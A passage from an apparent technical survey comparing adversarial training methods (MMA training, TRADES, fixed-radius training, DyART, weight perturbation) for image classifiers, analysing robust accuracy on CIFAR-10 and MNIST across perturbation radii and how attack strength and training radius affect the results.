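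Xu and colleagues also tested this preference for small margins in a network with a different normalisation layer. They compared $\alpha = 8$ with $\alpha = 0$, which weights all margins below the threshold equally and so has the same gradient as the ideal MMA hinge with $d_{\max}$ = 16/255. Using $\alpha = 8$ raised clean accuracy from 83.9% to 85.6% and accuracy at 8/255 from 49.7% to 50.0%. It lowered accuracy at 16/255 from 17.8% to 16.6%, so increasing $\alpha$ shifts robustness from large radii to small ones.

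MMA training reached 38.6% at 8/255 with this architecture, 11 points below DyART with equal weights. The difference must come from other parts of the method, such as the multiplier in the gradient, the sharper soft boundary, the search for boundary points or the weight on the margin term. Some of it may come from the ceiling, which was 32/255 for MMA training.

### Separating the components

Brooks and colleagues tried to find out which components matter by adding parts of DyART to the first-order loss of Elsayed and colleagues. They trained VGG-16, an older and smaller convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. To keep the comparison simple, they estimated the margin only to the highest-scoring wrong class and left out the synthetic images and the averaging of network weights over time that Xu and colleagues had used.

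They attacked each network at 8/255 with APGD-CE (the gradient attack on the cross-entropy) and with the full AutoAttack. For each method, the table shows the network they selected for its accuracy under APGD-CE. The weight on the margin loss is $\lambda$.

| Training method | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| First-order margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
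| With burn-in | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, $\lambda$ = 25 | 85.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, $\lambda$ = 1000 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| With margins from FAB | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| With margins from FAB and a soft boundary | 85.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and a heavier penalty on small margins are very helpful. They also conclude that more accurate margin estimates don't necessarily help, but that an accurate margin gradient greatly improves robustness.

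The AutoAttack results don't support the claims about burn-in and small margins. The network with 49.3% accuracy under APGD-CE has almost none under AutoAttack, a strong sign of gradient masking. Differences in APGD-CE accuracy between the first-order variants may therefore reflect how much each one masks its gradients rather than how large its margins are. The effect of the exponential cost is also confounded with that of its weight. At $\lambda$ = 25 it did no better than burn-in alone, and the large increase came only with $\lambda$ = 1000.

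The study doesn't show that accurate margin estimates are unimportant, because neither the networks with FAB margins nor those with first-order margins had any robustness under AutoAttack.

The claim about the margin gradient is more plausible, since only DyART remained robust under AutoAttack. But Brooks and colleagues inferred it by elimination and didn't train two networks that differed only in this gradient. Their results also suggest that an accurate gradient isn't sufficient. The DyART network with the highest clean accuracy classified 84.9% of clean images correctly and had 18.8% accuracy under APGD-CE, but only 0.01% under AutoAttack.

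## How the objectives compare on MNIST and CIFAR-10

When Ding and colleagues published MMA training in 2020, they compared it with fixed-radius training and TRADES at the same eight test radii on CIFAR-10 and the same four on MNIST. Today's best networks are much more robust than any of theirs, but the comparison is still useful because it shows how the ranking of the three objectives changes with attack size.

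### Networks and attacks

Ding and colleagues used one architecture for all the CIFAR-10 networks they trained themselves, a wide residual network with 28 layers and a width factor of 4 (WRN-28-4). The width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer. They trained one network at each of eight fixed radii from 4/255 to 32/255, then repeated all eight with a warm-up that raises the training radius gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs. For MMA training they tried ceilings $d_{\max}$ of 12/255, 20/255 and 32/255, with two random seeds each. They also downloaded two trained networks, the fixed-radius network of Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues.

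The researchers kept the version of the network with the largest average margin from each of their own training runs, as estimated on 5,000 validation images by the attack that MMA training uses. That rule suits MMA training, which maximises the average margin. Selecting by accuracy at one radius might have picked better versions of the fixed-radius networks for that radius.

The robust accuracies come from the combined direct and transfer PGD attacks described earlier. Each attack took 100 steps. Half used the cross-entropy, and half used a loss nearly identical to the logit margin loss.

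### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 32/255

The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the networks. The column headings are l-infinity test radii in units of 1/255, so the 0 column gives clean accuracy. For MMA training, the table shows the first of the two seeds.

| Training method | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, 8/255 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 26.6 | 12.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
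| Fixed radius, 16/255 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 33.6 | 22.7 | 13.4 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Fixed radius, 24/255, with warm-up | 58.4 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 32.1 | 23.8 | 15.7 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 12/255 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 24.1 | 11.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 31.5 | 18.9 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| TRADES, 0.031 | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 33.0 | 18.2 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

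The leader changes three times. MMA training with the low ceiling has the highest clean accuracy, and TRADES leads at 4/255 and 8/255. Fixed-radius training at 16/255 is narrowly ahead at 12/255, and the network with the warm-up leads from 16/255 onwards. Drawing straight lines between the tested radii gives approximate points at which the accuracy curves cross:

| Better at smaller radii | Better at larger radii | Curves cross near |
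|---|---|---|
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 12/255 | TRADES | 2/255 |
| Fixed radius, 8/255 | MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | 7/255 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | Fixed radius, 16/255 | 9/255 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | Fixed radius, 24/255, with warm-up | 12/255 |
| TRADES | Fixed radius, 16/255 | 12/255 |
| TRADES | Fixed radius, 24/255, with warm-up | 13/255 |
| TRADES | MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | 15/255 |

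Greater robustness at 16/255 comes with much lower clean accuracy. Compared with MMA training at the high ceiling, fixed-radius training at 16/255 gains 3.8 points at that test radius and loses 15.5 points on clean images. The warmed-up network gains 4.9 points at that radius and loses 26 on clean images. TRADES and MMA training are therefore candidates for a different use, in which the network must still classify about 85% of unaltered images correctly.

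Ding and colleagues also combined the warmed-up networks' votes on each image. This ensemble was a compromise, with 76.7% clean accuracy and 35.1% accuracy at 12/255, the highest in the study at that radius. Ding and colleagues warn that their attacks on ensembles may have been too weak.

Differences in accuracy at test radii beyond about 20/255 have little practical meaning. At 24/255, all six networks in the table do worse than a network that gives every image the same label, which classifies 10% of the images correctly at every radius. Fixed-radius training without a warm-up produced such a network at 28/255 and 32/255.

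TRADES also had the highest mean robust accuracy over the eight radii of any network in Ding and colleagues' study, at 23.7%, compared with 22.5% for MMA training with the high ceiling. The area under each curve up to 32/255 gives a mean capped margin of about 9.3/255 for TRADES and 8.9/255 for MMA training. MMA training therefore had the smaller average margin even though it maximises that margin directly, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

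### TRADES and MMA training above 8/255

In Ding and colleagues' results, TRADES outperforms MMA training against attacks up to 12/255, where it scores 33.04% against 31.49%, and falls behind at 16/255, with 18.23% against 18.91%. They describe the lead as ending sooner, writing that TRADES does better against attacks smaller than 12/255 and sacrifices robustness against larger ones.

That 0.68-point lead is very small, since accuracies near 18% on 10,000 test images each have a sampling error of about 0.4 points. The second MMA network with the same ceiling, differing only in its random seed, scored 18.24% at 16/255 and beat TRADES by a single image. At 20/255, both MMA networks lead TRADES by at least 1.5 points (10.2% and 9.9% against 8.3%), so the curves probably cross under these attacks. The crossing point is near 15/255 for one seed and 16/255 for the other.

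The perturbation size at which MMA training overtakes TRADES also depends on the strength of the attacks. With direct PGD attacks alone, this crossing point appears to be near 9/255, and at 16/255 MMA training has 30.0% accuracy while TRADES has 18.3%. Adding the transfer attacks lowers accuracy at 16/255 by 11.1 points for MMA training but only 0.03 points for TRADES, and the crossing point rises to about 15/255. The PGD attacks evidently missed many adversarial examples for the MMA network and very few for TRADES. A still stronger set of attacks could raise the crossing point further or eliminate it.

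The transfer attacks on the two methods differed in a way that could have favored TRADES. Perturbations transfer best between similar networks. Of the 32 CIFAR-10 networks that supplied perturbations, twelve were trained with some version of the MMA loss and none with TRADES, so every MMA network was attacked with perturbations from similar networks. An independent evaluation that runs the same direct attacks on both networks can check whether this difference favored TRADES.

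### The AutoAttack re-evaluation

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack evaluation lowered the measured accuracy of the MMA network with a ceiling of 32/255 from 47.18% to 41.44% at 8/255. TRADES scored 53.08% at 0.031, almost the same as the 52.92% that Ding and colleagues had measured at 8/255. The earlier attacks had therefore been adequate for TRADES but too weak for MMA training. The radius 0.031 is 7.9/255, which raises accuracy by about half a point compared with 8/255. Allowing for this, the lead of TRADES grew from 5.7 points to about 11.

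Croce and Hein also report the accuracy under each attack separately, which shows where the extra adversarial examples came from:

| Attack | MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255, at 8/255 | TRADES, at 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on the cross-entropy | 50.1% | 55.3% |
| APGD on the logits-ratio loss, untargeted | 50.3% | 54.0% |
| APGD on the logits-ratio loss, targeted | 41.7% | 53.1% |
| FAB, untargeted | 47.2% | 53.8% |
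| FAB, targeted | 42.5% | 53.5% |
| Square | 55.5% | 59.4% |
| AutoAttack | 41.4% | 53.1% |

An untargeted attack tries to reach any wrong class, and its direction depends on whichever one currently scores highest. A targeted attack aims at one wrong class throughout, then starts again with the next. Switching from untargeted to targeted attacks with the logits-ratio loss lowers accuracy by 8.5 points for the MMA network and 0.9 points for TRADES. All of Ding and colleagues' PGD attacks were untargeted, which probably explains most of the adversarial examples they missed.

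These results also show why Ding and colleagues' gradient-free attack on 100 images found no sign of gradient masking. The MMA network's gradients are useful to an attacker, since the targeted gradient attack is the strongest in the table and Square, which uses no gradients, is the weakest. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for nearly 6 more images in every 100 than all their attacks combined, so a strong enough attack on their 100 images should have found a few that they missed.

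AutoAttack also changes the comparison with fixed-radius training. Ding and colleagues had measured 44.7% accuracy at 8/255 for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and AutoAttack reduced this to 44.0%. That is 2.6 points higher than the MMA network's accuracy at this radius, and the Mądry network's clean accuracy is 2.8 points higher.

Croce and Hein report no results for the MMA network above 8/255, so their evaluation does not establish whether its lead over TRADES at 16/255 is real. Their results at 8/255 give a reason to doubt it, because AutoAttack found adversarial examples for 12% of the images that the MMA network had seemed to withstand. The lead at 16/255 is 68 images out of 1,891, so it would disappear if a stronger attack broke 4% of those images and left the TRADES result unchanged. The transfer attacks also showed that PGD misses more adversarial examples on the MMA network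 as the radius grows.

MMA training's lead over training at a fixed 8/255 is more secure at 16/255 than at 12/255. At 16/255, the MMA network has 18.9% robust accuracy and the other network has 12.3%, so a stronger attack would have to break more than a third of the images the MMA network still classifies correctly to remove the lead. At 12/255, breaking about 15% would be enough, which is not much more than the share AutoAttack broke at 8/255.

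*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) provides some independent support for fixed-radius training at large radii. It reports AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer residual network trained with ten-step PGD. Accuracy is 47.0% at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. These figures probably come from four separate networks, each tested at its own training radius, since a network trained at 8/255 would have almost no accuracy at 32/255. The 16/255 figure is within half a point of the 22.7% that Ding and colleagues found for their network trained at 16/255, so the high accuracy of fixed-radius training at that radius does not seem to come from weak attacks.

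### Other differences between the networks

The TRADES network differs from the MMA networks in more than its objective. According to Croce and Hein, it is a WRN-34-10, which has 34 layers and a width factor of 10. Its layers are two and a half times as wide as those of a WRN-28-4, so a typical layer has about six times as many weights. Zhang and colleagues also used a different training schedule and prepared the images differently.

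Mądry and colleagues' network gives some idea of how much network size matters. Croce and Hein list it as a WRN-34-10, like the TRADES network, and its training radius of 8/255 is almost the same as that of TRADES. The table compares these two networks and Ding and colleagues' smaller one trained at 8/255, all under Ding and colleagues' attacks.

| Network | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
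|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, WRN-28-4 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 4.7% |
| Fixed radius, WRN-34-10 | 87.1% | 68.0% | 44.7% | 25.0% | 12.2% | 5.2% |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 33.0% | 18.2% | 8.3% |

With the larger network, fixed-radius training gained two points of clean accuracy but showed no consistent gain in robustness. TRADES, with a network of the same size, is ahead of it by about 8 points at 8/255 and 12/255 and by 6 points at 16/255. So network size probably explains little of TRADES's robustness, unless TRADES benefits more from a large network than fixed-radius training does. When the two are trained at nearly the same radius, TRADES is ahead at every test radius from 4/255 to 32/255, which suggests that it does not give up robustness at large radii to gain it at small ones.

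A later comparison supports the result at 8/255. In their study of DyART, Xu and colleagues trained all the methods on the same large residual network. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, TRADES reached 54.3% accuracy and MMA training reached 44.0%. This gap of about 10 points is close to the gap between the original networks, so the difference in architecture does not explain the original gap.

The training radius is a more serious problem at 12/255 and beyond. TRADES used a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) for every image, while the MMA network could push margins out to 32/255. Ding and colleagues sensibly chose this pair for their similar clean accuracies, but they did not test TRADES at any other radius or penalty weight. If TRADES trails at 16/255, the cause could be its smaller training radius, half that size, rather than its loss.

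Random variation is also larger than the differences in question. The two MMA networks with a ceiling of 32/255 differ by 1.2 points at 8/255, and the two with a ceiling of 12/255 differ by 1.7 points at 16/255. In all three pairs, the seed shown in the main comparison has the higher average accuracy, though by less than 0.7 points. There is only one TRADES network, and another run can give quite different results. The TRADES network that Xu and colleagues trained at 8/255 had an accuracy of 21.6% at 16/255 under AutoAttack, about 3 points more than either network in the original comparison, and a clean accuracy of 82.9%.

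### MNIST and the drop beyond the training radius

On MNIST, the networks differ very widely at large perturbation radii. Ding and colleagues tested radii up to 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, using 50 direct PGD attacks on each network and many transfer attacks.

| Training method | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, 0.2 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 92.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
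| Fixed radius, 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 91.8% | 0.2% |
| Fixed radius, 0.3, with warm-up | 99.1% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| TRADES, 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 97.3% | 94.1% | 0.05% |
| Fixed radius, 0.4 | 96.6% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Fixed radius, 0.4, with warm-up | 99.0% | 98.1% | 96.3% | 93.0% | 79.0% |
| Fixed radius, 0.45, with warm-up | 98.9% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 93.3% | 87.3% |
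| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 0.45 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.6% | 85.2% |

TRADES is the most robust network up to 0.3, but it drops from 94.1% to almost nothing at 0.4, while MMA training drops only from 92.6% to 85.2%. From these two rows alone, TRADES appears to fail at large perturbations and MMA training does not.

The other rows point to the training radius instead. Every network trained at 0.3 has less than 1% accuracy at 0.4, whichever objective it used, and the network trained at 0.2 fails in the same way at 0.3. The networks trained at 0.4 or more have at least 77% accuracy at 0.4, except for one trained at 0.45 without a warm-up, which failed to train and has 11% accuracy at every radius. Fixed-radius training at 0.45 with a warm-up does slightly better than MMA training with a ceiling of 0.45. Ding and colleagues suggest that TRADES fails at 0.4 because its training radius was 0.3. They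 also acknowledge that MMA training has no benefit over the warm-up on this dataset, perhaps because the task is so easy that one radius suits every image.

The experiment included no TRADES network trained at 0.4 or 0.45, so it cannot show how TRADES would perform if trained at those radii. It does show that a calibrated loss does not by itself extend robustness beyond the training radius on MNIST. The bound behind TRADES covers only perturbations within that radius, so it does not imply robustness to larger ones.

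Accuracy falls abruptly past the training radius on MNIST but gradually on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. If a network treats every pixel darker than 0.35 as black, an attack of size 0.3 on a black background has no effect, but an attack of size 0.4 could push the whole background past that threshold. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have no such gap between pixel values. Ding and colleagues observed that networks trained at a fixed radius on MNIST usually have this sharp drop, but they did not test an explanation.

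A single average over radii would be misleading here, because whether TRADES or MMA training scores higher depends on whether the average includes the radius 0.4. Over all four radii, mean robust accuracy is 72.6% for TRADES and 92.9% for MMA training. Without 0.4, the means are 96.7% and 95.5%.

The ranking at 0.3 was the same under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured accuracies of 92.8% for TRADES, 91.4% for MMA training and 88.5% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Square was the strongest of the four attacks on all three networks but the weakest on the CIFAR-10 networks. Ding and colleagues relied on PGD, so the MNIST accuracies at 0.4 may be too high. The transfer attacks already lowered accuracy by 11 points for the network trained at 0.4 with a warm-up and by 3 points for the MMA network.

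### Results in the l2 norm

The l2 experiments compare only MMA training with fixed-radius training, because Ding and colleagues had no TRADES network for this norm. On CIFAR-10, the MMA network with a ceiling of 3.0 performs similarly to a network trained at a fixed radius of 1.0 when the test radius is small, and better when it is large. Clean accuracy is 82.1% for the MMA network and 83.3% for the fixed-radius network. Both reach about 46% at a test radius of 1.0, but at 2.0 the MMA network reaches 17.9% and the fixed-radius network 11.9%. A network trained at a fixed radius of 2.5 reaches 26.0% at a test radius of 2.0, but its clean accuracy is only 65.2%. The l-infinity results show the same pattern.

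On MNIST, MMA training with a ceiling of 6.0 matched or beat fixed-radius training at 3.0 at almost every test radius. On clean images, MMA reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for fixed-radius training. At a test radius of 3.0, both reached about 39%. Fixed-radius training at 4.0 with a warm-up had the highest accuracy at that test radius, 43.7%, but lowered clean accuracy to 93.7%.

Ding and colleagues also tested networks that Rony and colleagues had independently trained on perturbations from an attack that looks for the shortest successful one. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Rony and colleagues' network was within about 1.3 points of that of the MMA network with a ceiling of 1.0 at every radius. Croce and Hein confirmed this MMA network's accuracy at a radius of 0.5, measuring 66.1% under AutoAttack compared with 66.2% in the original evaluation. MMA training therefore does not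 always lead to overestimated robustness, but this network had a low ceiling and the test radius was small. The transfer attacks suggest that higher ceilings make the overestimation worse. They lowered the accuracy of the network with a ceiling of 3.0 from 22.1% to 17.9% at a radius of 2.0.

### The strongest results today

The accuracies above are now mainly of historical interest. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks with that of the 98 entries then in the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. The most robust entry, MeanSparse by Amini and colleagues, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy. The average robust accuracy of all 98 is 53.4%, about what TRADES achieved in 2019.

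All 98 entries date from 2018 to 2024, so the leading result in this 2026 catalogue is at least two years old. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first, by Bartoldson and colleagues, and probably relies on an earlier version of the ranking. Both networks are WRN-94-16s, which have more than three times as many layers as Ding and colleagues' networks and are four times as wide.

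Robust networks at this level are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, though the gap is smaller than it used to be. Bunzel found that the ten most robust networks average 93.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Across the whole list, robust networks average 7.6 points lower on clean images than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture.

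The ranking does not show which objective led to the progress. Bunzel lists what RobustBench records for each network: clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy, architecture, place and year of publication, and whether training used additional data. The list does not include the objective or the training radius. The best networks are much larger than those of 2019, and many were trained on extra images, so their lead over TRADES or MMA training cannot be credited to a better loss.

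Some strong recent results do come from objectives that build on the older ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a network by Cui and colleagues in ninth place. It uses the IKL loss, a revised form of the KL divergence penalty in TRADES. DyART, which maximises margins, reached 63.9% at 8/255 with synthetic training images, well above anything in the 2020 comparison but below the leading network's 75.3%.

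RobustBench tests every network on this list at 8/255 only. Two recent studies test several radii. In the study by Scionis and colleagues, only one pair of l-infinity curves crossed beyond the standard radius. The ranking was much more stable than in the 2020 comparison, perhaps because training at or near 8/255 has become the norm, whereas Ding and colleagues deliberately varied the training radius.

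*Auto-ART* (2026) presents a testing tool and applies it to ten networks from the ranking, including one by Wang and colleagues with 70.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its l-infinity tests use gradient attacks at radii of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, or about 3, 8, 13, 26 and 77 in units of 1/255. Most of the crossings in the 2020 comparison lie between 8/255 and 16/255. Only one of the five radii falls in that range, so the tests could easily miss a crossing or misplace it by several units of 1/255.

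## What happens when the training radius is enlarged

Ding and colleagues found that a larger training radius raised the accuracy of fixed-radius training at 16/255, but their experiments did not show whether the same was true of TRADES. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They trained an 18-layer residual network with each of four methods, including TRADES, at 8/255 and again at 16/255.

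### Doubling the training radius

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and under 100-step GAMA-PGD at the two larger test radii. Friendly adversarial training is a version of fixed-radius training that stops the attack soon after it succeeds.

| Training method | Training radius | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 30.8% | 15.8% |
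| Fixed radius | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 33.3% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 20.2% | 10.1% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 33.5% | 19.7% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 27.1% | 15.9% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 15.2% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 34.3% | 22.9% |

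With fixed-radius training, the larger radius raises accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points and lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. The networks trained with the smaller and larger radius are equally accurate near 9/255. With TRADES, the larger radius lowers accuracy at every perturbation size, by 5 points on clean images, 14 points at 8/255 and 9 points at 16/255, where accuracy falls to 10.1%, about chance level.

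Which of the two methods does better at a test radius of 16/255 depends on the training radius. TRADES is 3.5 points ahead when both train at 8/255 and almost 17 points behind when both train at 16/255. Doubling TRADES's training radius in the 2020 comparison would probably not have helped it against large attacks.

Weak attacks cannot explain the poor result for TRADES, because a stronger attack could only lower it further. The gain for fixed-radius training also looks real. That network had 32.3% accuracy at 16/255 under the gradient-free Square attack, higher than under GAMA-PGD, so there is no sign of gradient masking. However, Addepalli and colleagues list only one TRADES network trained at 16/255, and a different penalty weight $\beta$ might have given a better one.

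*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, a 2020 paper on friendly adversarial training, reports CIFAR-10 results for training radii from 0.03 to 0.15. With fixed-radius training, accuracy at a test radius of 8/255 rose slightly as the training radius grew, then dropped sharply once the training radius passed about 0.06, or 15/255.

A larger network can also improve accuracy at 16/255, with much less loss of clean accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 at 8/255 using TRADES with weight perturbation, and it reached 23.7% at 16/255. That is 3 points below the small network trained at a fixed 16/255, but the larger network's clean accuracy was 85.4%, about 20 points higher.

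### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, attacks the network's parameters as well as its images. Wu, Xia and Wang introduced it in 2020. Each training step first perturbs the images in the usual way. It then shifts the parameters a small distance in a direction that raises the training loss, computes the gradient at the shifted parameters, and applies the resulting update to the original ones. With $v$ for the shift and $L$ for the training loss on the perturbed images, the objective is

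$$\min_\theta \max_{v} L(\theta + v),$$

where $v$ must stay small relative to the parameters.

AWP is meant to find parameters around which the loss is flat. Suppose a network had one parameter, and two of its values both gave a training loss of 0.1. Shifting the parameter by $v$ raises the loss by $v^2$ around the first value and by $100v^2$ around the second. A shift of 0.1 then raises the loss to 0.11 at the first and to 1.1 at the second, so AWP favours the first. Addepalli and colleagues explain that a flatter loss surface helps robustness carry over from training images to test images.

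At a training radius of 8/255, AWP, which flattens the loss surface, raises the accuracy of TRADES by less than half a point at each test radius. At 16/255, it raises robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. TRADES with AWP is still less accurate at every test radius when trained at 16/255 than at 8/255, so AWP only partly offsets the harm from the larger radius.

### Small increases

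In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) raised the training radius by only 10% and 20%. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with and without 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The table shows robust accuracy against a mixture of strong gradient attacks at a test radius of 8/255.

| Training method | Training radius | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
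|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 8/255 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Fixed radius | 8.8/255 | 51.65% | 58.72% |
| Fixed radius | 9.6/255 | 51.81% | 58.77% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | 8.8/255 | 52.80% | 59.21% |
| TRADES | 9.6/255 | 52.50% | 58.64% |

In Gowal and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 alone, the best TRADES result is 0.9 points above the one at 8/255, nearly the same gain as for fixed-radius training. With the extra images, a radius of 9.6/255 adds 0.4 points for fixed-radius training but lowers the TRADES result by 0.8. Their results therefore support their claim that TRADES doesn't improve with the radius in the way fixed-radius training does only when the extra images are used.

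These differences are small. Ten repeated runs of fixed-radius training at 8/255 varied by about 0.25 points, and each result at a larger radius comes from the better of two runs. Gowal and colleagues also tested only at 8/255, so the experiment doesn't show what a slightly larger training radius does to accuracy under larger attacks.

Addepalli and colleagues found that increasing the training radius from 8/255 to 10/255 raised the accuracy of fixed-radius training at 16/255 from 15.8% to 18.2%. For TRADES with AWP, accuracy at 16/255 fell slightly, from 19.7% to 19.2%, and accuracy at 8/255 fell by a percentage point. They had tuned these networks to keep clean accuracy near 80%, so other settings may have changed along with the radius.

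### Possible reasons for the loss

Addepalli and colleagues point out that some images perturbed by 16/255 begin to look like another class, which makes training on the original label contradictory. This problem affects both TRADES and fixed-radius training, but fixed-radius training still gains accuracy at 16/255, so the explanation for the difference must involve something specific to TRADES.

Gowal and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that TRADES benefits less from a larger radius because it already balances clean and robust accuracy. Both $\beta$ and the radius affect this balance. For small perturbations, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of their size, so doubling the radius has about the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by four, for example from 6 to 24.

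A shift along the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness could account for the mixed results near 8/255, but it fits the results at 16/255 poorly. Such a shift should exchange clean accuracy for robustness, and the TRADES network trained at 16/255 lost some of both. A direct test would be to lower $\beta$ as the radius grows and compare networks with the same clean accuracy.

Another difference is that TRADES compares the output on the perturbed image with the network's own prediction, while fixed-radius training compares it with the true label. Take a two-class network and a feature that raises the true class's logit above the other by $k \ge 0$ on the clean image. Suppose the attacker can reverse the feature, so that it favours the wrong class by $k$, and the network has nothing else to go on. The fixed-radius loss is then $\log(1+e^{k})$, which is lowest at $k = 0$, so training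 removes the feature's influence. The TRADES loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-k}) + \beta\, k \tanh(k/2),$$

where the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. When $k$ is small, the first term falls in proportion to $k$, but the second rises only with $k^2$. The minimum is therefore always at a positive $k$. At $\beta = 6$ it is at about 0.08, which gives the true class a probability of 52% on the clean image and 48% on the perturbed one. The network is right before the attack and wrong after it, and no finite $\beta$ changes that.

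An attacker with a larger radius can reverse more features. TRADES should then keep more clean accuracy and less robustness than fixed-radius training, as it does at 16/255. But real images contain many features at once, and the example doesn't explain why the TRADES network also lost 14 points at 8/255.

The attack in TRADES may also be less effective, because the KL divergence can rise in directions that make the network more confident of the right answer. In the earlier two-pixel example, the correct class leads by 0.7, and a perturbation of size 0.2 can lower the lead to $-0.7$, where the divergence is 0.24, or raise it to 2.1, where the divergence is 0.18. If the random starting noise raises the lead slightly, PGD continues in that direction until the lead is 2.1, which makes the image easier to classify. An attack on the cross-entropy of the true label would always lower the lead.

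Gowal and colleagues compared attacks at 8/255. Using the KL attack in fixed-radius training lowered robust accuracy from 50.8% to 48.5% and raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 88.2%, as one would expect from a weaker attack. In TRADES, replacing the KL attack with a cross-entropy attack raised robust accuracy from 51.9% to 52.8%. With the extra images, however, the same change lowered it from 59.5% to 59.0%.

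The closest test at 16/255 is one of Addepalli and colleagues' experiments. They trained a network at a fixed 16/255 with a KL penalty that still used the clean prediction as its target, but their attack maximised the cross-entropy. They also used AWP. Here is how it compares with ordinary TRADES with AWP at the same training radius, with GAMA-PGD as the attack at both test radii:

| Attack during training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
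|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (TRADES with AWP) | 71.6% | 40.9% | 15.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% |

The second network is 10 points more accurate at 16/255 with the same clean accuracy, so a penalty that uses the network's own prediction as its target can work at this radius. The target is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of TRADES's failure. The attack is a more likely cause, but the two networks also differed in other ways, including the images used to choose the weight perturbation. In an experiment on Addepalli and colleagues' full method, oracle-aligned training, using the KL divergence in the weight-perturbation step lowered accuracy at 16/255 by only 1.6 points.

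Results also depend on how training reaches the large radius. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the radius gradually to 16/255 instead of fixing it there, the network trained with the cross-entropy attack reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 24.9% accuracy at 16/255. They also combined TRADES and AWP with a method by Shaeiri and colleagues that trains at a small radius and then briefly at a larger one. This gave the same 75.3% clean accuracy as plain TRADES trained at 16/255, but 22.6% accuracy at that test radius instead of 10.1%. The failure of TRADES at 16/255 therefore comes from a particular way of training with it, and does not show that its loss is unusable at large radii.

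### Unstable training at 8/255

TRADES can also fail at the usual radius, making a network look more robust than it is. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained an 18-layer residual network repeatedly at 8/255, changing only the random seed. They mostly used CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table compares two of their networks, both trained with $\beta = 3$.

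| Network | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

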